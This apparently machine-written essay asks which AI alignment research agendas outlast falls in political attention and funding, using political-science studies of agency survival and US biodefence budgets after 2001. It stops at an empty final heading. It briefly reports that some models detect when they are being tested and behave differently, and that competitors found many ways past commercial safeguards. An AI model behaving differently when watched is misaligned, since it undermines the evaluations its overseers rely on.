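# Which lines of alignment research survive downturns in political attention

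## What does it mean for a line of alignment research to survive a downturn?

Alignment research is work on making AI systems reliably do what their developers and users intend, and on checking whether they do. The UK AI Security Institute, in *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, adds that such systems should avoid harmful side effects and remain under human oversight. Many textbook definitions also mention an AI's goals and values. Casper and Mindermann (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, point out that scientists still don't know what coherent goals or values today's systems have, if any, so in practice most researchers study behaviour. "AI safety" is a wider term that also covers, for example, preparing society for accidents and attacks that nobody prevented.

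Governments and the public have given these problems a good deal of attention in recent years. Such attention tends to fade, and the research may or may not shrink when it does.

### The agendas

Most alignment researchers work on an agenda, meaning a line of research with a shared problem, method and group of people, rather than on alignment as a whole. The boundaries between agendas are rough. *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025*, an annual survey by Arb Research, sorts papers into agendas by similar methods, similar aims, or "something sociological about leaders and collaborators". Seven agendas, some of them families of smaller ones, cover a large part of the field.

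*Training methods* adjust a model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make its answers more like those that people or other models have rated well. Arb Research calls the everyday version "iterative alignment" and estimates that the equivalent of more than 500 full-time staff work on it, spread across most AI companies and with no leader.

*Mechanistic interpretability* is the study of what happens inside a trained network. Researchers break the network into components, work out what each one computes, and alter the components to check that they cause the behaviour. Some companies already use these techniques alongside other alignment tests, though Casper and Mindermann consider it unclear how often the techniques outperform simpler methods.

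*Evaluations* are tests of what a model can do, such as finding security holes in software, and of what it tends to do, such as deceiving its user. They have become harder to trust because some models can detect when they are being tested and behave differently.

*Scalable oversight* is the search for ways for people or weaker models to supervise a more capable system. In one version, two models argue against each other before a judge, on the theory that a true claim is ultimately easier to defend than a false one.

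*Safeguards against misuse* are defences such as filters and monitors that detect and block harmful requests or answers. They make attacks take more work but don't stop them all. Entrants in one large competition found over 60,000 ways past the safeguards of 19 commercial systems.

*Agent foundations* is the most theoretical of the seven. Its researchers try to describe mathematically what an agent is, what it means to optimise for something, and how an agent should make decisions. They hope the results will help align systems far more capable than people. Arb Research listed ten pieces of work on it for the year to November 2025.

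*Formal guarantees* are proofs that a system meets a written specification, or numerical bounds on its chance of failing to. Engineers hold jet engines and nuclear reactors to such standards, but Casper and Mindermann report that nobody can yet give strong assurances of this kind about how a leading AI model will behave.

### Attention, money and people

A downturn can be a fall in political attention, in funding, or in the number of people working in the field. Political attention is how much legislators, governments, news media and the public attend to an issue at a given time. An attention trough is a period when political attention is well below an earlier peak. A funding trough is a period when money for the field falls, whether or not attention does. People can also leave the field when neither attention nor funding has fallen.

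A British fund shows how loosely political attention and funding are connected. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced 60 grants under the Alignment Project, a £27 million programme, and said that applications for another round would open that summer. It later said on the site of *The Alignment Project* that applications were closed and a similar programme in 2026 was unlikely, although it expected to offer other academic grants. Official interest in the subject continued, and in May 2026 Singapore hosted more than 100 participants from 13 countries to agree on priorities for AI safety research. Other funding was growing too. Coefficient Giving, the field's largest donor, reported in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* that it was on track to commit over $1 billion in 2026. The 60 projects still had their grants. Research can outlast its fund by a year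 or two, so a downturn may take that long to show in the work.

Funding also doesn't guarantee that there are people to do the research. Coefficient Giving says that there are more promising projects than people to carry them out. If so, an extra million dollars buys less research than it seems to. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, has said that government AI safety institutes in the United States and Britain have struggled to retain staff, according to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. Such an institute can keep its budget and name but lose the people who knew how to do the work.

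### Who pays

AI companies probably bear the largest share of the cost of alignment research, mostly through salaries and computing power for their own employees. This is hard to check; Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a running list kept by a small grantmaking platform, covers donors and some government schemes but omits companies' in-house spending. Companies also fund outside research. OpenAI put £5.6 million into the Alignment Project, and the AI Safety Fund, described in the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, began in 2023 with money from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropies. Outside researchers may also need a company's permission to study its newest models. Industry dependence means reliance on AI companies for salaries, computing power, access to models or demand for results.

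Outside the companies, a few donors dominate funding. Coefficient Giving is by far the largest, and most of its money comes from the Facebook fortune of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Other funders on Manifund's list draw on some of the same donors. The Survival and Flourishing Fund ran for years on the money of one investor, Jaan Tallinn. Moskovitz joined him there in 2026, and both men also back a newer scheme called Lightcone Commons. If Moskovitz withdrew his support, all three funders would lose money. TNW reports that the next large wave of donations depends on shares in Anthropic and OpenAI, so funding from donors and companies may come to rise and fall together.

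Governments fund alignment research through their institutes and research agencies. CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, supports four projects in the British-led programme with up to $165,000 each for a year. In the United States, the defence research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation jointly run AI Forge, which funds university work on interpretability, control and robustness. Universities provide posts, students and some freedom to choose a topic, but project money usually comes from elsewhere. For example, the Alignment Project funds economists at Yale and MIT.

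A single group can draw on nearly all of these. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the security think tank CSET, and the companies' AI Safety Fund among the nonprofit laboratory's main supporters. Such a group has a fair chance of carrying on after one funder withdraws, while a group with only one funder would have to find another.

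### Three fates, and the trouble with names

A scheme from political science describes three things that can happen to a programme after the surge of attention that created it has passed. The programme can continue (maintenance), be replaced by another with a similar task (succession), or end without a replacement (termination). Maintenance is survival in the ordinary sense, while in succession only the task survives.

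It takes more than a research centre's name to tell whether an agenda has survived. For example, a university group called the Machine Honesty Lab might have eight researchers who build lie detectors for language models. Its grant runs out, and a year later a Centre for Trustworthy Computing occupies the same offices. If six of the eight still work there on the same detectors, under a name that a new funder prefers, the agenda has survived, but anyone who searches for the old name will conclude that it ended. If all eight have left and the new staff help banks comply with privacy law, the agenda has ended there, but anyone who counts research centres will record it as a survivor.

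Funders have renamed and replaced themselves often enough to make this a practical problem. Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving in November 2025 but kept its main donors, which is clearly maintenance. In August 2026 the charity EA Funds closed its Long-Term Future Fund and opened a Transformative AI Fund, with a new head and much the same remit. That is succession, although several of the old managers plan to go on making grants through other bodies. The companies' AI Safety Fund looks closer to termination, because Manifund found no new grantees in 2026 and concluded that the fund was winding down.

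An agenda must also have been through a downturn to count as having survived one, which is easy to forget when a field is growing. Ten years of rising budgets are very little evidence of what would happen if funding fell in the eleventh.

### What an observer can count

Staff numbers are the most direct sign of survival, but the available counts are guesses. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* estimates about 600 full-time equivalents in technical AI safety, based on an intuitive figure for each organisation drawn from team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published work. For earlier years it assumes each organisation has had its current staff since it was founded, so Google DeepMind, with 30 safety staff in the data, is also given 30 in 2010. This method can show that an organisation closed but not that it shrank, and shrinkage is what one would most want to see in a downturn. The counts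 also depend on how the field is defined, since Arb Research's figure of more than 500 for everyday training work alone would make up most of that 600. Estimates for single agendas have very wide ranges. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025*, the web version of Arb's survey, gives between 2 and 20 staff for the branch of scalable oversight that uses weaker models to supervise stronger ones, so nine in ten of them could leave without changing the estimate.

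Budgets look like a firmer measure of survival, but the public record of them is far from complete. For example, Coefficient Giving's own grants database omits a $160 million award to Resolution, a new alignment organisation. Omitting one grant of that size can hide a fall in total funding or create the appearance of one.

Publications are easy to miscount. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (Finke, 2026) compares companies' reputations for safety with what they publish, but a reader noticed that Anthropic puts many of its safety articles on a second website, which the count had apparently missed. Lists compiled by hand also contain errors. One researcher complained that the titles listed for their work in Arb Research's survey matched no real papers. A year without publications is also weak evidence that work has stopped. Arb lists organisations that were active but published nothing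 that year separately from its "graveyard" of work known to have stopped.

New entrants show whether an agenda can replace the people it loses. Counting how many are still working on it three years later is a better measure of this than counting grant applications. The Alignment Project's first round drew over 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, a large number for a field this size, but people apply partly because money is available. Some applicants will have redescribed work they were already doing, and most of the roughly 740 who weren't funded may never work on alignment again. The three-year count has its own limitation, since the downturn may be over before the count can be made.

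### Four explanations

Institutional anchoring is one possible reason some agendas survive a downturn and others don't. An agenda is anchored when it has support that somebody must deliberately decide to remove, such as a law, an agency, a budget line or a university post. If anchoring is what counts, anchored agendas should outlast those funded by short grants, even where the anchored work is of little use to anyone else.

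A line of research might also survive because it serves goals other than the one that brought it attention. A method for reading a model's internals, for example, might also help an engineer find out why a product keeps failing. If this explanation is right, the other users keep the work going, and the evidence would be money from people who don't much care about alignment.

The third explanation concerns one kind of user, AI companies, which may need the results to make a product behave as intended or to satisfy customers and regulators. A line of research should then survive while companies need it, regardless of what legislators are discussing, and its chances should fall if the companies' needs change or their revenue drops.

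A line of research may also survive because its researchers stay. Sociologists call it abeyance when a small, committed group keeps a movement or field going until conditions improve. The same names would then appear on papers before, during and after the downturn, even as the researchers' employers and funders changed.

An agenda with a government home, several outside uses, eager companies and loyal staff will probably last, but its survival won't show which of the four advantages mattered. Agendas that had only one of these advantages are the informative cases.

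## What is left when political attention moves on?

The best-known account of how attention fades is the issue-attention cycle, which the economist Anthony Downs described in *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), while American interest in the environment was surging. Downs argued that public alarm about a domestic problem depends less on how bad conditions are than on a regular pattern of rising interest followed by boredom. The pattern has five stages, which vary in length but nearly always come in the same order.

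In the *pre-problem stage*, a bad condition alarms some experts but not the public. The condition is often worse at this stage than when the public later notices it. In the next stage, *alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm*, a dramatic event such as the American urban riots of 1965 to 1967 makes the public notice the problem, and people feel sure that society can solve it fairly soon. Downs thought this confidence came partly from pressure on American politicians to claim that every problem has a solution.

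The mood changes with *realising the cost of significant progress*. A real solution would require a great deal of money and sacrifices from people who benefit from the way things are. Cars cause smog, for example, but millions of people like being able to drive. This stage gradually turns into a *gradual decline of intense public interest*, as some people become discouraged, some avoid the subject because they find it threatening, and others get bored. By then, another issue has usually begun to alarm the public.

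The last stage is the *post-problem stage*, in which the issue gets little attention apart from occasional revivals. Downs wrote that any new institutions, programmes and policies set up during the surge "almost always persist" and often have some effect after the public has lost interest. He therefore expected a problem that had been through the cycle to receive more attention and effort, on average, than one the public had yet to discover.

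Not every problem goes through the cycle. Downs thought the problems likely to do so shared three features to some degree. Most people suffer from the problem much less than some minority does, the arrangements that cause it also benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and it isn't exciting in itself, or no longer is. The public paid attention to the riots while television showed them every night, and lost interest when the riots stopped.

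AI alignment fits this description only in part. Few people have so far suffered serious harm from a misaligned system, and a great many find AI useful. But AI makes dramatic news every few months, so attention to it may not fade as attention to poor schools or traffic congestion does.

### The example Downs chose

For research, the important part of the theory is its claim that what governments build when attention peaks will last. Downs's example was the Office of Economic Opportunity, which Congress created in 1964 to run much of President Lyndon Johnson's War on Poverty. The office paid local antipoverty bodies, known as community action agencies, directly instead of through state governments. By 1972 poverty had faded as a public issue, but the office still existed.

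*A Mission Without Precedent* (LaRochelle, 2023) describes the end of the Office of Economic Opportunity. President Richard Nixon's administration had already been moving the office's programmes to other departments, and in January 1973 Nixon announced that he would close it. He appointed an acting director, Howard Phillips, who told the local agencies to start winding down. The office had almost no public support by this time, but its more than 1,000 unionised staff and the local agencies across the country that depended on its grants sued to stop the closure. A federal judge ruled that it was illegal, because Congress had never acted on Nixon's proposal and the administration had skipped the required steps for abolishing an agency. Phillips resigned shortly afterwards.

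This is a clear case of institutional anchoring, because a law protected the office when hardly anyone outside it cared whether it survived. But the lawsuit saved only an antipoverty agency, not its research programme. In December 1974 Congress replaced the office with the Community Services Administration, a smaller agency that mainly delivered services. By then the office's research and demonstration work, which Nixon had once called its most important function, had gone piecemeal to older departments.

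The successor's budget peaked at over $2 billion in the 1980 financial year. Nearly three-quarters of that was emergency help with energy bills, so the total was a poor guide to the health of the agency's usual work. President Ronald Reagan's administration closed the agency on 30 September 1981. Reagan's officials had studied Nixon's failure and this time got Congress to pass a law first. They put an experienced administrator, Dwight Ink, in charge of the closure, and he consulted the unions and leading Democrats. LaRochelle thinks this competence was a large part of why the closure succeeded, along with weaker unions and a more confident conservative movement.

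The same law created a block grant, a sum for the states to distribute, and reserved 90% of it for bodies that kept the main features of the community action agencies. The federal agency was gone, but the local ones could continue with federal money. Whether Downs was right about persistence therefore depends on whether one looks at the federal agency or the local ones. The timing also fits poorly with a simple link between attention and survival. The public had lost interest in poverty years before 1981, but the federal agency lasted until a new government that strongly disliked the programme abolished it.

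### Half a century of reorganisations

One agency can't show how often such bodies last. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) is an attempt to test Downs's ideas across the whole US federal government. Peters and Hogwood used the official *United States Government Manual* to list all 2,071 organisational changes between March 1933 and July 1982. They sorted these by policy area and coded each as an initiation (a new organisation), a succession or a termination. They preferred organisations to budgets as a sign of political attention because somebody has to decide to create or abolish an organisation, while a budget can grow without any such decision when more people qualify for a benefit.

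Peters and Hogwood's tables contain 786 initiations and 973 successions, which leaves 312 terminations. Replacement was about three times as common as outright abolition, and it tended to follow a burst of initiations. In commerce, an area that expanded greatly under the New Deal of the 1930s, successions made up 38% of changes in that decade and 76% in the next. They suggest several reasons for this. Some problems go away, as when a war ends. Governments that build in a hurry make mistakes that they later have to correct. Sometimes the only way to extend a programme is to replace the body that runs it, and sometimes a new government wants something else.

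Organisational activity had a clear peak decade in almost every policy area, such as the 1930s for agriculture, the 1940s for defence, the 1960s for welfare and the 1970s for energy. Peters and Hogwood also compared the peaks in twelve of these areas with 79 Gallup polls that had asked Americans to name the country's most important problem. In seven areas, organisational activity peaked in the same decade as public concern, and in four it peaked in the decade after. Welfare was the only area where government activity peaked first. Decades are too coarse to show much about cause and effect, but the results fit a government that responds to public concern, sometimes late.

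Downs's claim about lasting effects also seemed to hold. Across five areas, activity averaged 66% higher after the peak decade than before it. This is the study's most useful figure on what a surge leaves behind, but it is weaker than it looks. Peters and Hogwood don't show how they calculated it. One of the five areas is education, which peaked in the 1970s by their own counts, so it had no later decade to compare. They left out housing, which peaked early enough, in the 1940s. Their "decades" are also unequal, because the 1930s begin in March 1933 and the 1970s run to the middle of 1982. The table below divides their counts by the number of years in each period, for the five areas that peaked in the 1940s or 1960s.

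| Policy area | Peak decade | Changes per year before the peak | Changes per year after the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence | 1940s | 1.9 | 4.6 |
| International affairs | 1940s | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Housing and urban affairs | 1940s | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| Welfare | 1960s | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Transport | 1960s | 2.2 | 1.8 |

Three areas rose and two fell. On this evidence, something often remains after a peak, but not reliably. Two of the three areas that rose are defence and international affairs, where the Cold War is an obvious alternative explanation.

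Counts of organisational changes also make a decade in which the government abolished six offices look as active as one in which it opened six. Policy can change a good deal while the organisation stays the same. Peters and Hogwood themselves mention the Army Corps of Engineers, which rethought its approach to the environment with no significant change of structure. The counts also don't measure how much money an organisation had or how much work it did, so a laboratory could lose half its researchers without affecting them.

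### Two rival accounts

Critics of Downs say that his cycle has too many stages and that he overlooked how linked issues can raise or suppress attention to one another. Two other theories reject the idea of a cycle and lead to different expectations about research.

The sociologists Stephen Hilgartner and Charles Bosk argued in 1988 that social problems compete for space in "public arenas" rather than following a natural life course. These arenas include legislatures, courts, the news media, private foundations and the research community. Each has a limited carrying capacity, set by things like a newspaper's pages, a committee's schedule or a foundation's budget. Drama and novelty help a problem win a place, as does a good fit with the culture and the interests of powerful groups. A problem can lose its place when the audience has heard the same claims too often or a rival problem comes along,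 even if the problem itself is just as bad as before.

Nisbet (2006) examined why plant biotechnology had remained less controversial in the United States than in the rest of the world. The technology was much the same everywhere, so the difference probably came from how journalists, campaigners and officials in each country dealt with it.

If Hilgartner and Bosk are right, research on a problem can do well after news coverage fades, because foundations and scientists choose among problems in their own way. But people in each arena watch the others to see what matters, so grants will probably be harder to win for a problem that journalists and legislators have both dropped. No problem is guaranteed a minimum of funding either, since a strong enough rival could take a foundation's whole budget. Researchers would have good reason to attach their work to whichever problem was rising, and programmes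 whose methods served several problems would have several chances of keeping their support.

Baumgartner and Jones, in *Positive and Negative Feedback in Politics*, ask why government policy hardly changes for years and then changes a great deal at once, a pattern they call punctuated equilibrium. Most of the time, policy is subject to negative feedback, in which pressure in one direction produces pressure in the other. If one interest group gains too much, for example, its opponents organise and push back. Occasionally positive feedback takes over, and each change makes another more likely. Leaders talk about an issue because the public is worried, which worries the public more. In these periods governments create new institutions and redesign or destroy old ones. The resulting institutions then settle into a routine.

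A short political episode can commit a government to spending for decades. Jones (2003) gives an example from US Social Security, the public pension scheme, which Congress greatly expanded in 1950. Real spending grew by 3% in the financial year before the change took effect, 25% in the next year, 37% in the year after that, and at least 10% in each of the following three. Much of the cost came later still, as newly covered workers retired. Few research programmes have this kind of built-in growth.

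This theory suggests that research funding will jump during a surge of political attention and then stay near its new level, because the agency, its routines and its specialists are all hard to change. A gradual loss of public interest would do little harm. The danger would come from the next burst of political activity, which might give the research a larger institutional home or take away its current one.

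Yearly figures for research spending could distinguish the three accounts. On Downs's account, spending should fall slowly to a level above where it started. On Baumgartner and Jones's, it should stay level, with rare jumps. Hilgartner and Bosk's implies no typical pattern, because everything depends on the competition. The history of the Office of Economic Opportunity looks most like Baumgartner and Jones's pattern. The office survived for twelve years under Nixon and the next two presidents, then ended suddenly under Reagan, though it lost programmes to other departments throughout.

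### How often governments abolish agencies

Political scientists have also tested persistence directly by counting how many agencies disappear. *Do Adaptation and Selection Affect the Survival of Public Organizations?*, by Kuipers, van Witteloostuijn and colleagues, compares two studies with very different results. Herbert Kaufman's pioneering 1976 study found that only 15% of the US federal agencies that existed in 1923 had disappeared by 1973. David Lewis followed 426 federal organisations over a period of almost the same length, from 1946 to 1997, and found that 60% had not survived.

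Part of the gap comes from differing definitions of death. Lewis counted an organisation as dead if its name and function had both changed. Kaufman counted it as dead only when the boundary around the group of people had disappeared. Many of Lewis's deaths would therefore be successions in Peters and Hogwood's terms. *Organizational Demography* describes an even broader definition, under which a new name alone can mark the end of an organisation's previous form. It gives the example of the Dutch air traffic control service, which continued as an organisation after changing its name in 1998.

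Kaufman's method also made agencies look more durable than they were. He compared the agencies that existed in 1923 with those in 1973, so he missed any that appeared and disappeared between those years, including some wartime bodies of the 1940s. The agencies he did follow from 1923 had already survived their early years.

Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, used a revised version of Lewis's data that left out agencies Congress or the president had meant to be temporary and didn't count a mere name change as a death. Of the 398 remaining agencies, all founded between 1946 and 1997, 227 (57%) had ended by the close of 1997, a risk of roughly 3.6% per year. "Almost always persist" is therefore wrong about the American government in this period if it means that the agency itself lasts for decades, but it may well be right if it means that somebody goes on doing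 a similar job, because so many closures involved a replacement.

Downs had written in an earlier book that "the older a bureau is, the less likely it is to die". Carpenter and Lewis doubted this. They reasoned that politicians can't tell at first whether a new agency will do what they want, and learn slowly because failures are rare. Closing an agency is also expensive and almost impossible to undo, so a sensible politician will wait. The risk of closure should therefore start low, rise as evidence comes in, and fall again for agencies that have proved themselves.

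To test this, they fitted several statistical models of the hazard, which is the risk that an agency closes at a given age if it has survived that long. In one model, the risk falls from the start, as Downs expected, if the parameter σ is above 1, and rises to a peak before declining if σ is below 1. The estimate was 0.74, with a standard error of 0.05, which is clear evidence that the risk rises and then falls. The timing of the peak is less certain. It comes at about five years in the raw data, and between two and twelve years depending on the model.

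That leaves a programme most at risk of closure some years after its founding, when the excitement that created it has often gone. But Carpenter and Lewis didn't measure public attention or test whether closures followed visible failures. The curve could look much the same whether politicians had learned that an agency was bad or had lost interest in it.

Their other results bear more directly on anchoring. Other things being equal, the yearly risk of closure was about 65% lower for agencies created by an act of Congress than for those created by executive order. Having a separate line in the federal budget made no clear difference. The risk was about 60% higher when the president was from a different party than the one in office when the agency was founded. It was over 60% higher when one party held both the presidency and Congress, and higher still when full control passed from one party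 to the other.

Carpenter and Lewis also found that agencies were less likely to be closed when the government had a large deficit, even though politicians usually justify closures as a way to save money. They attribute this to the short-term cost of closing an agency, which includes severance pay, help for displaced staff and moving its duties elsewhere. The effect was weaker once they allowed for the number of agencies founded each year. They looked only at formal closures, so deficits could still have meant smaller budgets for the agencies that survived.

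Kuipers and colleagues studied 142 independent federal agencies, concentrating on deep changes, in which an agency rethinks its goals. They found that such changes neither helped nor harmed an agency's survival to a significant degree, although Hilgartner and Bosk's theory gives some reason to expect that agencies last by adapting. Pressure from an agency's surroundings, including competition with similar bodies, seemed to matter more, especially during what they call an organisation's adolescence.

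All of this evidence is about administrative agencies. Lewis excluded research and educational institutions and advisory commissions from his data, so the figures can't be applied directly to laboratories or grant programmes. The closest case that Carpenter and Lewis discuss is the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on the technical and scientific effects of its decisions. The office was safe while Democrats controlled Congress, but Congress abolished it in 1995, after Republicans had taken over. The new leadership said it wanted to save money, but many Republicans also resented the office's expansion into subjects outside its original remit, such as health care.

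## What happened to biosecurity research after 2001?

The studies of agency survival leave out laboratories and research grants, but American spending on biodefence, or protection against deliberate attacks with germs or toxins, funded many of both after 2001. In September and October 2001 somebody posted letters containing anthrax spores to news organisations and two US senators, and five people died. The FBI later alleged that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the Army's biodefence laboratory, who killed himself as the bureau was preparing to act. By 2008 the government had put $41 billion into civilian biodefence, according to Scientific American's *Postal Anthrax Aftermath*.

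Biosecurity funding rose quickly after 2001. In January 2002 President George W. Bush signed a $2.9 billion bioterrorism bill. Many of the country's roughly 2,000 public health laboratories bought equipment, hired staff and arranged round-the-clock cover, according to *Giants on Clay Feet*, a history of these laboratories. The largest change for researchers was at NIAID, the infectious disease institute within the National Institutes of Health. NIAID's *Open Letter in Science Regarding NIH Biodefense Funding* (2005) reports that its biodefence budget rose from $42 million in 2001 to $1.6 billion in 2004. No comparable attack followed, so the later budgets are a fair test of what lasts once alarm fades.

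### One purpose or several

The federal government keeps no official total for biodefense spending, according to Watson and Watson's *Funding and Organization of US Federal Health Security Programs* (2017). The best substitute is a yearly count by analysts at the Center for Health Security, then part of the University of Pittsburgh's medical centre. In *Federal Agency Biodefense Funding, FY2013-FY2014*, Sell and Watson counted $78.8 billion over fourteen financial years, using the president's request as the figure for 2014.

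The programmes were sorted by purpose. A strictly biodefence programme, such as research on an anthrax vaccine, deals only with deliberate biological threats to civilians. A multi-purpose programme has at least one major part devoted to biodefence but also serves other goals, such as understanding infectious disease. Multi-purpose programmes received 82% of the money.

The table below compares funding in 2006, after the initial surge, with funding in 2012, the last year for which Sell and Watson had actual spending figures. The first two rows are totals, and the rest are individual multi-purpose programmes.

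| Budget line ($ millions) | 2006 | 2012 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All strictly biodefence programmes | 670.7 | 478.3 | −29% |
| All multi-purpose programmes | 5,168.9 | 5,081.3 | −2% |
| NIAID biodefence and emerging disease research | 1,604.0 | 1,307.8 | −18% |
| Preparedness grants to state and local health departments | 823.0 | 657.4 | −20% |
| Preparedness grants to hospitals | 474.0 | 375.0 | −21% |
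| National stockpile of medicines and vaccines | 474.0 | 533.8 | +13% |
| Defence Department research on biological defence | 307.2 | 609.1 | +98% |
| BARDA, which pays for late-stage drug and vaccine development | 0 | 415.0 | new |

Having a second purpose appears to have protected programmes well. In 2010, strictly biodefence funding was 35% below its 2006 level, while multi-purpose funding was 1% above it, so the gap is not a result of choosing 2012 for the comparison.

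These figures are in nominal dollars. Consumer prices rose by about 14% between 2006 and 2012, so even the multi-purpose programmes lost roughly that much purchasing power. The comparison also leaves out Project BioShield, a fund for buying drugs and vaccines, because Congress released its money in large amounts in 2004, 2005 and 2009. Sell and Watson also warn that agencies had merged some biodefence programmes into broader budget lines, which makes funding look higher than it was.

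Two other features of the accounts exaggerate the gap. The $415 million for BARDA (the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority) in 2012 came out of BioShield's reserve, which the same tables had already counted as strictly biodefence money in earlier years. Without it, multi-purpose funding fell by about 10%. And a $54 million line for advanced drug development, classed as strictly biodefence in 2006, disappears in 2009, when BARDA's line appears among the multi-purpose programmes. If BARDA took over that work, part of the apparent fall comes from a programme changing category as its mission broadened. Leaving the old line out reduces the drop in strictly biodefence funding to 22%, so a gap remains after both corrections.

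The gap between multi-purpose and strictly biodefence programmes is also a gap between averages. The multi-purpose total held up largely because BARDA and the Defence Department's research together gained $717 million, while NIAID's research and the two grant programmes lost $561 million. One multi-purpose programme, the Metropolitan Medical Response System, ended. It had helped 127 areas plan for attacks with weapons of mass destruction, and has had no federal funding since 2011, according to *Healthcare Preparedness*. The Defence Department's work with foreign laboratories on dangerous pathogens, which Sell and Watson class as strictly biodefence, more than tripled, from $70 million to $230 million. Having several purposes seems to have improved a programme's chances of survival, but fell far short of guaranteeing it.

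### Research and preparedness grants

NIAID's biodefence research fared hardly better than the preparedness grants between 2006 and 2012, but the two diverged over a longer period. NIAID's total budget rose from about $4.4 billion in 2006 to $6.6 billion in 2026, according to Federal Budget IQ, a consultancy. That increase of about half is probably a little less than inflation, and the total includes work unrelated to biodefence, such as research on HIV.

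The grants shrank even without adjusting for inflation. *Reexamining Health-Care Coalitions in Light of COVID-19* gives the hospital programme's budget as $515 million in 2003 and $275.5 million in 2020. By 2024 it had fallen to $240 million, while health departments received $654 million, according to CIDRAP's *Nearly $900 million in HHS preparedness funds lack coordinated oversight, report says*. *Strengthening US Public Health Preparedness and Response Operations* (Watson, Nuzzo and colleagues, 2017) puts the fall in health department grants at 40% from the 2006 peak. It gives that peak as about $1 billion, compared with $823 million in the budget table, so it probably includes money that Sell and Watson left out, such as funds solely for pandemic flu.

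Watson and colleagues report that local health departments had also lost more than 51,000 jobs since 2008. *Adapting to the Changing Climate*, a study of local health departments, gives a similar number for state and local departments together, equal to 22% of the local workforce and 17% of the state workforce. The main cause was the recession, which forced states and cities to cut their own spending. Most of the lost jobs weren't in biodefence, but in 2011 alone, 23% of local departments reduced or ended their emergency preparedness services.

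Outside uses don't easily explain this difference, because the planners and laboratories that the grants supported could also respond to emergencies such as a hurricane or a flu outbreak. A more likely reason is that the grants depended on health departments that were in decline. *Public Health Emergency Preparedness After COVID-19* (Sharfstein and Lurie, 2023) describes preparedness offices with closets full of expensive new computers while the rest of the health department faced cuts year after year. It argues that policymakers had assumed the departments could already do their ordinary work. NIAID, by contrast, was a large permanent institute that funded many other things, and it could keep a laboratory going by supporting a different project there.

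### Ten years of money at once

A company that develops a smallpox treatment has only one important customer, the government, which may lose interest before the treatment is ready. The Project BioShield Act of 2004 tried to solve this problem by letting the health department contract to buy a fixed quantity at a fixed price up to eight years before delivery, a limit later raised to ten. The department could pay up to half of the total as the company met agreed milestones, and the rest depended on delivery.

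To make the promise believable, Congress used an advance appropriation to provide $5.593 billion at once for 2004 to 2013. Congress meant to spare the programme a yearly contest for funds, and the money helped BioShield through an early failure. The first contract, worth $879 million, was with VaxGen, a small company, for a new anthrax vaccine. VaxGen missed a milestone, the department cancelled the contract in 2006, and almost all the money went back into the reserve.

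Later Congresses still removed $2.291 billion, about 40% of the fund, according to *The Project BioShield Act*, a 2014 report by the Congressional Research Service. They cancelled only $25 million of that and moved $1.825 billion to BARDA, $304 million to basic research at NIAID and $137 million to pandemic flu. The advance appropriation therefore kept the money in the field but did much less to keep it for its original purpose.

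When the ten-year arrangement ended, Congress authorised up to $560 million a year but provided only $255 million for 2014, less than the average of $330 million a year that the health department had previously committed. Drug developers said that a multi-year fund made it easier to attract investors and win approval from their managers. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Budgeting for Medical Countermeasures*, from about 2017, called for a return to multi-year funding because yearly funding had raised doubts about whether the programme would last.

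But 2014 was also the first year in which BARDA received its own money for this work instead of drawing on BioShield's reserve. It got $415 million, which brought the two programmes' new money to $670 million, more than the old fund's yearly average for both. By 2026 BioShield's appropriation had grown to $850 million and BARDA's to $1.05 billion, according to ASPR (2026), the preparedness agency that runs them. BioShield evidently didn't need an advance appropriation to survive. Companies may still have turned down projects they would have attempted with a firmer promise of funding, but those decisions wouldn't appear in budget figures.

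### Did the money distort microbiology?

In March 2005, 758 microbiologists published an open letter in *Science* to Elias Zerhouni, the director of the National Institutes of Health. They objected that biodefence was drawing money away from research that mattered more to public health. Richard Ebright, a Rutgers scientist who helped organise the letter, had compared grants awarded before and after the change in policy. Funding for bacteria that are rare or absent in the United States, such as anthrax, had risen fifteenfold since 2001, while grants for basic research on other bacteria had fallen by 27% to 41% (California Healthline, *Scientists Send Petition to NIH Over Concerns About Shift in Funds*). The 41% fall was in work on model microorganisms, which biologists study to learn how cells work in general (UCSF, 2005).

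NIAID replied that the biodefence money was additional. The government had already decided to spend it, and university microbiologists might have got much less if the Defence Department or the Department of Homeland Security had received it instead. NIAID's budget outside biodefence grew by 52% between 2000 and 2005. The number of project grants outside biodefence rose from 3,168 in 2000 to 3,478 in 2003, then fell to an estimated 3,280 in 2005.

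NIAID also criticised the letter's figures. Ebright's data came from four review panels, but by 2004, 30 panels were considering grants on how bacteria function. He had also compared a five-year period with one that was eight months shorter. That difference alone would make an unchanged field appear to shrink by 13%, and adjusting for it reduces the reported decline from 27–41% to roughly 16–32%. The missing panels are a more serious flaw, because grants may have moved to panels he didn't count. NIAID's own count, which covers all the panels, shows more awards for bacterial physiology after the biodefence money arrived.

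A growing total budget is a good answer to the charge that NIAID took money from other research, but a weaker answer to the charge of distortion, since the total can grow while the study of model bacteria shrinks. NIAID's list of biodefence organisms had more than 50 entries, including influenza, salmonella and drug-resistant tuberculosis. Spending on salmonella research rose by 270% between 2000 and 2004, and NIAID credits biodefence for much of the growth in spending on food- and water-borne germs, the group that includes salmonella. The broad list let the money support a good deal of ordinary microbiology, but it also gave scientists a strong reason to choose an organism on the list. A field can keep its budget and its people through a downturn in this way, but its researchers can still end up studying different questions.

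### BioWatch and the value of what survives

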